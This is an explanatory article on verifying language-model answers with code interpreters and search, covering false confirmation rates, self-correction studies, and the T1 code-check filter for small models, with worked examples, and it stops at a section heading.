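# Checking language-model answers with code interpreters and search tools

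## What a tool check is and why a model needs one

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text one short piece at a time, choosing each piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. The text is fluent whether or not it is true. Models add numbers wrongly, misdate events and cite web pages that do not exist, and often nothing in the wording reveals the error. One remedy is a tool check, which uses an outside program to check an answer after the model has written it. The program can be a code interpreter, which runs code and returns the output, or a search engine, which returns passages of text.

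*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) gives an example in which a small language model has to add 321 apples to 237. It answers 556, but the correct sum is 558. When the same model has to review this answer, it adds the numbers again, gets 556 again and accepts the answer as correct.

In a tool check, the model that wrote 556 is the generator. The verifier, which may be the same model in a second role, checks whether 556 is right. It writes a tool query, here the one-line program `print(237 + 321)`. The interpreter runs the program and returns 558, which is the evidence. The verifier compares 558 with 556 and gives the verdict "fail". For a factual claim, the tool query would be a few search words and the evidence would be the passages the search returns. A verdict can also be "undecided", for instance when no passage mentions the claim.

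### Answering with a tool, checking with a tool, marking against a key

Many models use a code interpreter to help work out an answer. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model writes some reasoning and a program, the interpreter runs the program and returns the output, and the model writes its next step, continuing until it commits to a final answer. If the model misread the question when it wrote the program, the mistake carries over into the answer, and the loop may have no step that looks for it.

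A tool check uses a tool, such as a code interpreter or search engine, to judge a finished answer. In practice, this overlaps with using tools to produce the answer. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that stronger models test more of their intermediate results as they work, and a verifier can run a new program to check an answer that a program produced. The distinction still matters when someone reports that a check raised accuracy. In their 2024 critical survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues object to experiments that give the verifier a search engine but not the generator. The generator could have searched before answering, so part of the apparent gain may come from the search engine rather than from checking.

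A tool check also differs from marking against an answer key. In reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for right answers, "verifier" usually means a program that compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against prepared tests. Both methods require someone to know already what the right result looks like, which isn't the case in ordinary use.

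Even programs that mark answers against a key make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of a program that rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2". It also cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. But such error rates measure how well a program recognises an answer it already has, so they show very little about how well a model with an interpreter or a search engine can judge an answer without a key.

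### Three steps, one of them done by the tool

Every tool check consists of writing the query, running it and reading the result. Write $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer under test, $\pi$ for the verifier model and $T$ for the tool. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Kang, Jeong and Cho use, the check is

$$c_1 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y), \qquad e = T(c_1), \qquad c_2 \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, y, e)$$

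where $c_1$ is the tool query, $e$ the evidence, $c_2$ the verdict, and the sign $\sim$ means that the model generates the item on the left from what stands behind the bar. The tool $T$ appears only in the middle. The model $\pi$ does the rest, and it can err both times.

In the first step, the verifier might write `total = 556; print(total)`. The interpreter prints 556, which matches the answer, so the verdict is "pass". A less obvious failure is a word problem in which someone takes apples away, but the generator and verifier both treat it as addition. The program then computes the wrong quantity with correct arithmetic, and its agreement with the answer looks like confirmation.

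The third step can fail even when the evidence is clear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a set-up in which models test the web links in their own answers and replace the dead ones. With OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were dead, compared with 0.6% for the larger GPT-5.1. The small model called the link checker but then proposed the same dead links again, and 48 invented addresses remained through up to 14 rounds of correction.

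### Two kinds of wrong verdict

Setting undecided cases aside, a verdict and the truth can combine in four ways.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict: pass** | correct confirmation | false confirmation |
| **Verdict: fail** | false rejection | correct rejection |

Much of the literature uses "false positive" for a false confirmation and "false negative" for a false rejection. The false confirmation rate is the share of wrong answers that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that fail.

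To tell whether a check is worth having, we need to know how often it passes right answers and how often it passes wrong ones. Suppose a generator answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a verifier passes 63 of the 70 right answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Of the 78 answers that pass, 63 are right, or 81%, so a user who accepts only passed answers gains 11 percentage points in accuracy. If the verifier instead passes 27 of the 30 wrong answers, 63 of the 90 passed answers are right, which is 70%, the same as without a check. This second verifier still gives the right verdict on 66 of the 100 answers, but using it doesn't improve accuracy. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the verifier gain as the percentage of passed answers that are right minus the percentage of all answers that are right. The gain is zero whenever a verifier passes right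 and wrong answers equally often.

### Several answers to one question

A model picks its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Drawing several answers is called sampling, and there are a few standard ways to choose among them.

A majority vote returns the most frequent answer and needs no verifier. Best-of-N samples N answers, scores each one with a verifier and returns the one with the highest score. The verifier is often a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers by quality. A filter removes answers that fail a check, and it combines well with the other methods. For example, T1 applies a tool filter first and then ranks the remaining answers with a reward model.

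Suppose seven samples of the apple question give 556 three times, 558 twice, and 568 and 658 once each. A majority vote returns 556, because the model makes that mistake more often than it gets the sum right. A filter that runs the addition keeps only the two samples that give 558. But when the wrong answers differ from one another, a majority vote works well with very little effort, so it is the natural baseline for any check.

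### Why a model's review of its own answer is a weak check

The simplest check is to ask the model to review its own answer, without any tool. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this on the models of that year. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then used the review to answer again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% correct to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The total loss was 13 answers in a sample of 200, so its exact size is uncertain, but accuracy fell in nearly every test. GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% on 1,221 multiple-choice questions of common sense, where the wrong options tend to look relevant and a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. The size of the loss also depended on how the request was worded.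 For GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K, it ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points after one round.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure, and Huang and colleagues traced these to the experiments' design. Some experiments had used the reference answer to decide when to stop, which prevented the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4 improved from 95.5% to 97.5% under that rule, but someone who already has the reference answer doesn't need the model. Another experiment had asked for a passage containing 20 to 30 given words, but the first request didn't make clear that all of them had to appear. When it did, first drafts covered 81.8% of the words, and a review lowered the figure to 75.1%. A third method had several copies of a model debate each other. With nine answers per question, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 88.2% for a simple majority vote.

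Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the wider literature a year later and found no major work in which a model, through prompting alone, reliably corrected its own best first answer on general tasks. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback or after training on large sets of example corrections. The models could revise an answer well enough when told what was wrong with it, but they could not judge the answer themselves. The exceptions were tasks where judging is much easier than answering, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately.

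All of this predates reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer and re-check it unprompted. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this re-checking helps. They ran 3,427 solutions from each of eight such models on five sets of maths problems and marked every point where a candidate answer appeared. Over 90% of the re-checks left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first candidate answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the total and added between 1.4 and 3.5 points of accuracy.

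The 90% figure overstates the problem because many of those first answers were right and should not have changed. The small gain in accuracy is more informative, and other work on single models is consistent with it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that when DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it fixed only five failed answers, and all five fixes concerned formatting.

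Having a model review its answer in a separate step does not solve the problem, because models tend to accept their own wrong answers as correct. Lu and colleagues had 37 models with downloadable weights check answers on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from an unrelated model family. In the two Qwen families where the researchers could compare versions before and after reasoning training, the training made models better at checking other families' answers but also made them accept their own wrong answers more often.

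*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that every verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer to a question about a medical image if it had produced that answer itself. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier is in general and how persuasive each generator's errors are. The second adjustment matters because some models may make errors that are hard for any verifier to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions to difficult maths problems than in other models' solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's.

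However, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that having models review their own answers without tools improved results on every benchmark, on average across five models. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, where DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 78.6% to 92.7%. Results were more mixed on harder general questions because the review also changed some right answers to wrong ones. The paper did not compare the review with a majority vote using the same amount of computation, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

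*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models, including the newest ones. Each model had to pick the best of four designs for a computer system, using a simulator with a planted flaw. The flaw made the simulator recommend the wrong design in half of the problems, while in the other half it still recommended the right one. Each model then received a second prompt to review its choice. After the review, GPT-6 Astra's right choices rose from 153 to 166 out of 174. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 wrong choices but changed 15 right ones to wrong ones.

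| Study | Model | Task | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stav and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1 | logic puzzles | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | hard reasoning, multiple choice | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | expert-level questions | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Hwang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | system design | 9.8% | 8.6% |
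| Hwang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | system design | 17.8% | 5.7% |
| Hwang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | system design | 8.0% | 0.6% |

*Percentages are shares of all questions in the test.*

So the 2023 claim that models cannot correct themselves no longer holds for the strongest models. The design experiment favors self-review, though, because the models could open files during the review that they had skipped before. GPT-5.6 Sol had looked at the flawed part of the simulator in only 4% of its first attempts but in 80% of conversations by the end, so much of its review was a first reading. GPT-6 Astra had read that code every time before it first answered, so its improvement is better evidence that it reconsidered its work. Neither result shows whether a fresh second attempt would have done as well.

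Review seems to help most when an answer can be tested directly. For example, one can check a proposed solution to a logic puzzle by putting the values into the formula and seeing whether it holds. A recalled fact can't be tested this way. As Lu and colleagues point out, judging an answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as giving one, so a model that has a politician's birthplace wrong will probably not correct it by rereading its answer. A search result can supply the missing knowledge. In arithmetic, the method is easy to state but hard to carry out, and an interpreter can help by doing the calculation. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), review raised an early OpenAI model's GSM8K score by 2.1 points with an interpreter and lowered it by 1.8 points without one.

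## A complete check from query to filtered answer

This section follows T1, the system behind the apple example, because Kang and colleagues published its prompts, its selection rule and counts of what its filter removed. They built it in April 2025 for very small language models and tested it on three of them, SmolLM2 with 0.36 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The steps are the same for models of any size, but models this small get some sums wrong that larger ones get right, so the size of T1's gains is a poor guide to how much the large models of 2026 would improve.

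In T1, copies of one small model do everything except run the tool. One copy writes 64 solutions to each problem, another writes programs that test them, and a third scores the solutions.

### From a solution to True or False

Kang and colleagues illustrate the check with a word problem about sheep. The generator correctly works out that three places have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gives the total as 250 instead of 260.

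The verifier receives the question and the whole solution, along with an instruction to write a Python program that prints True if the solution is right and False if it is wrong. For the sheep, such a program could be as short as this:

```python
sheep = [20, 80, 160]
print(sum(sheep) == 250)
```

The interpreter runs the program and prints False, so T1 discards the solution. The printed word is the verdict, so no model has to read the evidence. That removes one of the two places where a verifier can go wrong, but the verdict then depends entirely on the program.

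The prompt therefore requires the program to be a single block, print only True or False, and use only the modules `math`, `cmath` (for complex numbers) and `sympy` (for exact algebra). The program must keep fractions and square roots exact rather than convert them to decimals. Where decimals are unavoidable, it must compare them with `math.isclose`, which tolerates a tiny difference. Python stores most decimals in rounded form, so it calculates 0.1 + 0.2 as slightly more than 0.3, and a strict comparison would reject a right answer.

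Some checking programs solve the problem independently instead of only repeating the solution's arithmetic. In one test problem, half the value of 3x − 9 is x + 37, and the task is to find x. The generator multiplied both sides by 2, wrote 374 instead of 74, and ended with x = 383. A reward model that reviewed the solution in words approved every step. The checking program instead solved the original equation with `sympy`, compared the result, 83, with the generator's 383, and printed False. A program like this can catch an error anywhere in the working, provided that the verifier has copied the equation correctly from the question.

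Small models need training before they can write such programs. Kang and colleagues had a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, write four programs for each training problem, then trained the small models to imitate them, a method called distillation. The filter stayed competitive when the small models were trained on a tenth of the examples. When the 1-billion-parameter model rejected a solution, GPT-4o mini's program also rejected it 87% of the time. But the small model rejected only 69% of the solutions that GPT-4o mini's programs rejected, and an 8-billion-parameter model did no better. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o mini, whose own programs can be wrong.

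To reduce the effect of a faulty program, T1 writes four programs for each solution and passes the solution if any of them prints True.

### Ranking the answers that pass

Several solutions usually remain after filtering, and they may give different answers, so T1 has a second stage in which a reward model scores them. Kang and colleagues tried two kinds of reward model. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, and T1 uses the score of the last step. A generative reward model first writes a review of the solution and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is right. Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes", averaged over eight reviews.

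Write $f(x,y)$ for the tool's verdict on answer $y$ to question $x$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score. The selection rule is

$$y^* = \underset{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_N\}}{\arg\max}\; f(x,y) \times r(x,y)$$

where "arg max" means the answer for which the product is largest. For an answer that passes, the product is simply its reward score. For one that fails, it is zero, however high the score.

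The experiments used a variant that also counts how often an answer occurs, which *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls weighted majority voting. It adds up the scores of all solutions that end in the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest sum. Suppose three solutions to the sheep problem end in 250, with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, and two end in 260, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The sums are 1.9 and 1.7, so the weighted vote returns 250, which is wrong. After the code check sets the scores of the three wrong solutions to zero, the sums are 0 and 1.7, and the vote returns 260.

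If every solution fails, all the products are zero and the rule can't choose between the answers, so the check needs a fallback. In their theoretical analysis, Kang and colleagues assume a random pick from all the answers, which amounts to ignoring the filter for that question.

### Why a small model needs the interpreter

Before testing the full system, Kang and colleagues ran a simpler experiment on arithmetic alone. They generated equations that added and subtracted 3 to 10 three-digit numbers. For each length, 500 equations had the right result and 500 had a result that was off by at most 5%, so a verifier that guessed would be right half the time.

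When Llama 1B reasoned about each equation in words, its accuracy dropped sharply as the sums grew longer. The accuracy of Llama 3B, which has three times the parameters, stayed steady. Most of the drop disappeared when the 1B model wrote a short program and an interpreter ran it.

This task is the easiest possible case for a tool because the calculation is already written out. Given 412 + 385 − 127 = 690, the verifier only has to copy the equation into a comparison, and the interpreter prints False because the result is 670. The experiment shows that an interpreter makes up for weak arithmetic, but it does not measure how often a small model would write the wrong calculation if it had to work out from a story which numbers to add.

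Kang and colleagues explain the result in terms of memory. Suppose a verifier must judge equations of the form a + b = c, where a and b are whole numbers below some limit M. There are about 2M³ such equations, or two billion when M is 1,000. They use an earlier theorem about learning to argue that a verifier with almost no errors must store an amount of information proportional to M³. A verifier with a tool that does the addition does not need to store any of this information.

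The argument treats addition as a huge table of unrelated facts, but a model that had learned the short rule for addition would not need the table. The figure of zero also holds only if the model already uses the tool without error. Kang and colleagues describe the theory as an idealised illustration. It suits recalled facts better than sums, because a model cannot work out a fact such as a politician's birthplace from a rule.

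### Results on mathematics problems

The main tests used GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The table gives the percentage of problems solved using a generative reward model. All columns after the first use 64 solutions per problem.

| Model | Test | One solution | Majority vote | Reward model | Code check and reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
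| SmolLM2, 0.36 billion | MATH500 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | MATH500 | 26.0 | 42.8 | 44.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | MATH500 | 27.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 |
| SmolLM2, 0.36 billion | GSM8K | 10.9 | 28.5 | 31.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | GSM8K | 44.3 | 61.7 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | GSM8K | 50.0 | 69.5 | 71.9 | 74.6 |

Most of the improvement over a single solution comes from sampling 64 solutions and taking a vote, which needs no verifier. For Llama on MATH500, the reward model alone did slightly worse than the vote. The code check then added 5.2 points. The largest gain, 8.5 points, was for the smallest model on the easier test.

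Very little of the gain from the code check comes from giving each solution a second look. Kang and colleagues tested this by replacing the code check with a second pass by the generative reward model, without any tool. Llama then scored 46.0% on MATH500, compared with 45.4% with one pass and 50.6% with the code check.

They also tried each stage alone. On MATH500, Llama scored 47.4% with only the process reward model, 52.4% with only the code check and 53.2% with both. Adding the reward model to the code check gained 0.8 points, or four problems out of 500. The reward model is meant to catch errors that the program cannot, such as a misread problem, but at this size it seems to catch few of them.

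The code check uses few tokens (the short pieces of text that models write) compared with a generative reward model. A solution took about 570 tokens, the reward model's reviews about 4,430 and the checking code about 610, so adding the code check increased the tokens used for verification by 14%. On MATH500, a 1B reward model with the code check outperformed an 8B reward model without it. A process reward model writes no text, so adding the code check to one roughly doubles the total number of tokens generated. In that case, when the token budget is small, the tokens are better used to generate more solutions.

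The code check, fixed at 1B, helped less as the reward model grew from 1B to 8B, but it still helped. This is one reason to expect the same filter to help less with a strong model.

The gains also varied by subject and difficulty. With Llama and a process reward model, the code check helped most in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability, but it lowered the score in geometry. It raised scores at levels 2 to 4 and slightly lowered them at level 5, probably because mistakes on hard problems are more often in the approach than in the arithmetic, and a small model that cannot find the right approach cannot write a program for it either. Geometry is also harder to turn into a few lines of Python. But MATH500 averages about 70 problems in each of its seven subjects, so one problem changes a subject's score by more than a point, and small drops may be due to chance.

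### How far a filter can raise accuracy

Whether a filter helps depends on three numbers:

- $a$ is the share of answers that are right before the filter.
- $s$ is the share of right answers that pass.
- $f$ is the share of wrong answers that pass, which is the false confirmation rate. Without brackets, $f$ is a rate and has nothing to do with the single verdict $f(x,y)$ above.

Out of all answers, a share $as$ is right and passes, and a share $(1-a)f$ is wrong and passes. The accuracy among the answers that pass is therefore

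$$\text{accuracy after filtering} = \frac{as}{as + (1-a)f}$$

The filter helps if this is greater than $a$. Dividing both sides by $a$ and multiplying by the denominator gives $s > as + (1-a)f$. Subtracting $as$ leaves $(1-a)s > (1-a)f$, and so, as long as some answers are wrong,

$$s > f$$

A filter helps only when it passes right answers more often than wrong ones, however many of its verdicts are correct overall.

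The improvement is the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues use. In these letters it is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{a(1-a)(s-f)}{as + (1-a)f}$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ is small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so the same filter can help a weak generator considerably but a strong one very little.

Kang and colleagues also prove that, for a generator that is right half the time, best-of-N returns the right answer more often when the verifier rejects more of the wrong answers. In the formula, this means lowering $f$ while $s$ stays fixed. A real filter seldom lowers $f$ alone, because a faulty program can also reject right answers, which lowers $s$.

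### What the filter removed in T1

Kang and colleagues give the counts needed to apply the formula to Llama on MATH500 with the generative reward model. Llama generated 64 solutions to each of 500 problems, for a total of 32,000. The total numbers of right and wrong solutions in the first row below are calculated from the reward model's published rates.

| | Right solutions | Wrong solutions | Share right |
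|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | about 8,610 | about 23,390 | 27% |
| Accepted by the reward model | 6,684 | 4,179 | 61.5% |
| Accepted by the reward model and the code check | 6,398 | 1,948 | 76.7% |

T1 runs the code check first, but the order does not affect the last row because a solution must pass both stages. Applying the reward model first shows what the code check adds. Of the 10,863 solutions the reward model accepted, the code check removed 2,231 wrong ones and 286 right ones, or nearly eight wrong solutions for every right one.

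The three numbers for the code check are

$$a = \frac{6684}{10863} = 0.615, \qquad s = \frac{6398}{6684} = 0.957, \qquad f = \frac{1948}{4179} = 0.466$$

and the formula gives

$$\frac{0.615 \times 0.957}{0.615 \times 0.957 + 0.385 \times 0.466} = \frac{0.589}{0.768} = 0.767$$

The code check raises the share of right solutions by about 15 percentage points because it passes nearly all of the right solutions that reach it and slightly less than half of the wrong ones. The 46.6% probably understates how well the check works on its own, since the reward model has already removed many wrong solutions, perhaps including the most obvious ones.

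If the generator were right 95% of the time and $s$ and $f$ stayed the same, the share would go from 95% to 97.5%, which halves the errors but adds only 2.5 points. In practice $s$ and $f$ would also change, because a strong generator makes different errors, which may be harder to catch.

The share of right solutions rose by 15 points, but the share of problems Llama solved rose only from 45.4% to 50.6%. Many of the right solutions belong to easy problems that the weighted vote already got right, so removing wrong solutions there doesn't change the score. Filtering also can't help with problems for which none of the 64 solutions is right.

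This second limit can be large. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) studied an older and larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves the average problem in a MATH sample 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include at least one right solution for 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### More samples do not remove the ceiling

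Iyengar also works out what happens to a filter as the number of samples grows. Suppose that a system draws N answers to one question, picks at random among those that pass, and counts as wrong if none does. Let $P = as + (1-a)f$ be the chance that a single answer passes. If the answers are independent of one another, the chance of returning a right one is

$$\frac{as}{P}\left(1 - (1-P)^N\right)$$

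The part in brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction in front is the accuracy after filtering, and N does not appear in it.

If the generator gets a question right 30% of the time, and the filter passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the system returns a right answer 27% of the time with one sample, 58% with four and 66% with sixteen. A thousand samples would still give 66%, because with sixteen at least one answer almost always passes, and only 66% of the answers that pass are right. Raising that figure requires a better filter, a better generator or a better way to choose among the answers that pass.

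T1 does the last of these by ranking with a reward model. Iyengar shows that a system which always returns the top-scoring answer has a different accuracy ceiling, which depends on how often the answers with the very highest scores are right. This ceiling may be above or below the average accuracy of the answers that pass. A reward model that gives its highest scores to a few persuasive wrong answers can do worse than picking a passing answer at random.

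An experiment by Lu and colleagues is consistent with this. They paired 12 models as generator and verifier in all 144 combinations and let each generator keep answering until the verifier accepted an answer, for up to ten attempts. If the verifier accepted none, they kept the last one. The verifier gain, calculated beforehand from a single round of verdicts, predicted the actual improvement, and much more accurately with ten attempts than with three. Someone deciding whether a filter is worth running can therefore estimate $a$, $s$ and $f$ on a sample of questions with known answers before doing any repeated sampling.

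### Right answers that the filter throws away

In T1, the code check rejected 286 correct solutions that the reward model had accepted. T1 multiplies each solution's reward score by the code check's verdict, which is 0 for a rejected solution, so all 286 scored 0. The reward model can only rank the solutions that pass the code check.

One published example shows how the check can reject a correct answer. The problem is to evaluate an operation on two numbers, defined as √(ab + a) / √(ab − b), when a = 9 and b = 2. The generator correctly answered 3√3/4. The verifier's program used the right formula but still printed False.

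Kang and colleagues attribute this to `sympy` comparing the form of two expressions, which can differ even when the values are equal. The mismatch here comes from the program's division step, because 27 / 16 in Python gives the decimal 1.6875 instead of an exact fraction. The program therefore compared a rounded decimal, 1.29903…, with the exact expression 3√3/4, and `sympy` does not treat those as equal. The prompt's rules about exact fractions and `math.isclose` were meant to prevent this, but the small model followed neither.

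Losing one right solution out of 64 often does no harm, since another with the same answer may pass. But all 64 solutions to a problem come with the same question, so the verifier may write much the same faulty program for each and reject every right one. The total of 286 doesn't show whether the verifier rejected a few right solutions to each of many problems, which would hardly matter, or every right solution to a handful of problems, which would leave no right answer to choose for those problems.

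A less strict design would show the program's output to the reward model and let it weigh that output against the rest of the solution. Kang and colleagues suggest this as a possible remedy, and they had already tested something similar. They trained Llama 1B to work like Themis, an earlier system in which the verifier writes and runs code during its review and then gives one overall score. The trained model beat reward models without tools on the MATH problems but scored lower than T1. For a model that small, T1's strict filter worked better, even though it loses some right answers. A larger model might use the evidence better.

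### The same check with passages in place of a program

For factual claims, T1 replaces the interpreter with a search over Wikipedia. It uses the question and the solution as the search query, so the verifier does not write one. The search fetches the three best-matching article summaries using BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The small model then reads the three summaries and checks the solution against them, statement by statement.

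Here the model doesn't have to write the query, but it does have to judge what the evidence means. In the maths version, it writes the query and the tool's output is the result of the check.

The prompt tells the model to use only the passages and to check only the factual statements leading up to the final answer, not the answer itself. A statement that the passages neither confirm nor contradict counts as correct. The model writes four such reviews, and the solution passes only if all four find no false statement. When a search returns nothing relevant, nearly every solution should pass, right or wrong, so $s$ and $f$ are both close to 1 and the filter has no effect.

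Kang and colleagues tested this version on health, economics and history questions from MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice benchmark in which most questions have ten options. Llama 1B generated 64 solutions per question, and a process reward model scored them.

| Method | Health questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 31.1% |
| With three retrieved Wikipedia passages | 34.1% |
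| With ideal documents | 43.0% |

The gain of three percentage points from real retrieval is too small to rely on, because it amounts to about four questions. Zeng and colleagues' test set, which supplied the questions, has 150 per subject before duplicates are removed and 140 in health afterward. Kang and colleagues describe the results with retrieved passages as somewhat unstable across the three subjects and attribute this to the varying quality of the passages.

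The ideal documents raised the score by almost 12 points, or about 17 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance. But GPT-4o, a far larger model, wrote these documents, one for each question, rather than a search engine finding them. Such a document can be exactly on topic, which a Wikipedia summary rarely is, and it brings GPT-4o's own knowledge into the check. The 43.0% score is best taken as an estimate of what a 1-billion-parameter verifier can do when it is given the right information.

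The reward model in this comparison was also a fairly weak baseline. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of reward model across all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, using verifiers of 8 and 14 billion parameters. Models that score each step, like the one T1 used here, did no better than models that give the whole solution a single score. Models that write a review and then judge the solution as a whole did best. T1 used that kind for some of its maths tests but not for MMLU-Pro, so part of the gain from checking facts might disappear when compared with a better reward model.

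## Checking calculations with a code interpreter

A request to check an answer with code does not specify what the program should compute. For example, the program below tests the answer "4" to the equation x² − 7x + 12 = 0 in two ways. It uses `sympy`, the exact-algebra module that T1's verifier also used.

```python
from sympy import symbols, solve

x = symbols("x")
expression = x**2 - 7*x + 12

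print(expression.subs(x, 4) == 0)        # substitute the answer: True
print(set(solve(expression, x)) == {4})  # solve afresh: False
```

Suppose a model answers 4 when asked to solve x² − 7x + 12 = 0. One test substitutes 4 for x, gets 16 − 28 + 12 = 0 and accepts the answer. A second test solves the equation, finds 3 and 4, and rejects the answer because 3 is missing. The first test is wrong if the question asks for all solutions, and the second is wrong if it asks only for the larger one. The verifier therefore has to determine what the question asks for before choosing a test.

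### Five ways to turn an answer into a program

Substituting the answer back into the problem is often the easiest check to write, because the verifier doesn't need a method for solving the problem. But the program tests only the conditions the verifier writes down. It can't detect a missing solution, and it will accept a negative length unless it also tests that the length is positive. In *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, a model has to construct an object with given properties. Human reviewers check whether each of the benchmark's checking programs tests all the essential constraints and rejects plausible but incomplete objects.

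A counting question shows how the other checks differ. Suppose the generator is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 3 or 5, and it adds the 333 multiples of 3 to the 200 multiples of 5 to get 533. The right answer is 467, because 66 numbers are multiples of both and were counted twice.

A program can check an answer by recomputing its steps. Here it would compute 333 + 200, get 533 and mark the answer correct. Recomputing catches arithmetic errors and shows which step went wrong, but it doesn't check whether the generator's method was right.

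A program can also search all cases:

```python
print(sum(1 for n in range(1, 1001) if n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0))  # 467
```

This line follows the question almost word for word, so the verifier has few chances to repeat the generator's mistake. The method works only when there are few enough cases to check. Twenty people can sit in a row in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which is too many for any interpreter to go through, and a program that stops early may miss the case that matters.

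The verifier can solve the problem afresh with its own method and compare the two results. This can expose an error anywhere in the working, but the verifier has to be able to solve the problem, and if it is the same model as the generator, it may repeat the generator's mistake. When the results differ, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to identify which.

The weakest check is whether the answer has a property that any right answer must have. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, a speed must have units of distance over time, and the count in this example can't exceed 1,000. The answer 533 passes that last test, as most wrong answers would. But failing such a test is strong evidence of a mistake, and a verifier can often run one even when it can't solve the problem.

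### Letting the model choose the check

In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the 2023 version of GPT-4 that could write and run Python as it worked. They added "please verify your answer using code interpreter" to the prompt. The model solved the problem, wrote code to test its answer and ended with one of three verdicts. If the verdict was "True" or "Uncertain", it gave the answer. If the verdict was "False", it was supposed to write a new solution and test that too, but it sometimes stopped there without another test.

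The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH, the larger set from which MATH500 comes.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Code while solving, no separate check | 69.69 |
| The same, with a check in words | 69.29 |
| The same, with a check in code | 73.54 |
| Check in code, weighted vote over 16 solutions | 84.32 |

The generator had the interpreter in every row, so the 3.85-point gain doesn't come from giving a tool only to the verifier, the flaw Kamoi and colleagues found in other experiments. Checking in words gave no overall gain and lowered the score in four of the seven subjects. Checking in code raised the score in all seven, but the gains were uneven. Number theory rose from 77.2% to 85.6%, while geometry rose only from 53.4% to 54.0%. Many number theory questions reduce to a short calculation or search, whereas a geometry problem may depend on a figure that the model must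 first turn into equations.

The method in the last row is a weighted majority vote like T1's, except that each solution's weight depends on its verdict instead of a reward model's score. "True" gets the largest weight and "False" the smallest. For example, suppose the weights are 1 for "True", 0.5 for "Uncertain" and 0.2 for "False". If three "False" solutions give 12, that answer scores 0.6. If one "True" and one "Uncertain" solution give 15, that answer scores 1.5 and wins. T1's filter is equivalent to giving "False" a weight of zero. With a small positive weight, a correct solution still adds to its answer's score when a faulty program rejects it.

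Zhou and colleagues report that this vote beat a plain majority vote at every number of samples they tried. But the rise from 73.54% to 84.32% reflects both the weights and fifteen extra solutions per problem, and as with T1, much of it probably comes from the extra solutions. Answers with the verdict "True" were right about 96% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how well the check works, because answers to easy problems are the easiest for a model to confirm.

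### Comparisons that reject right answers

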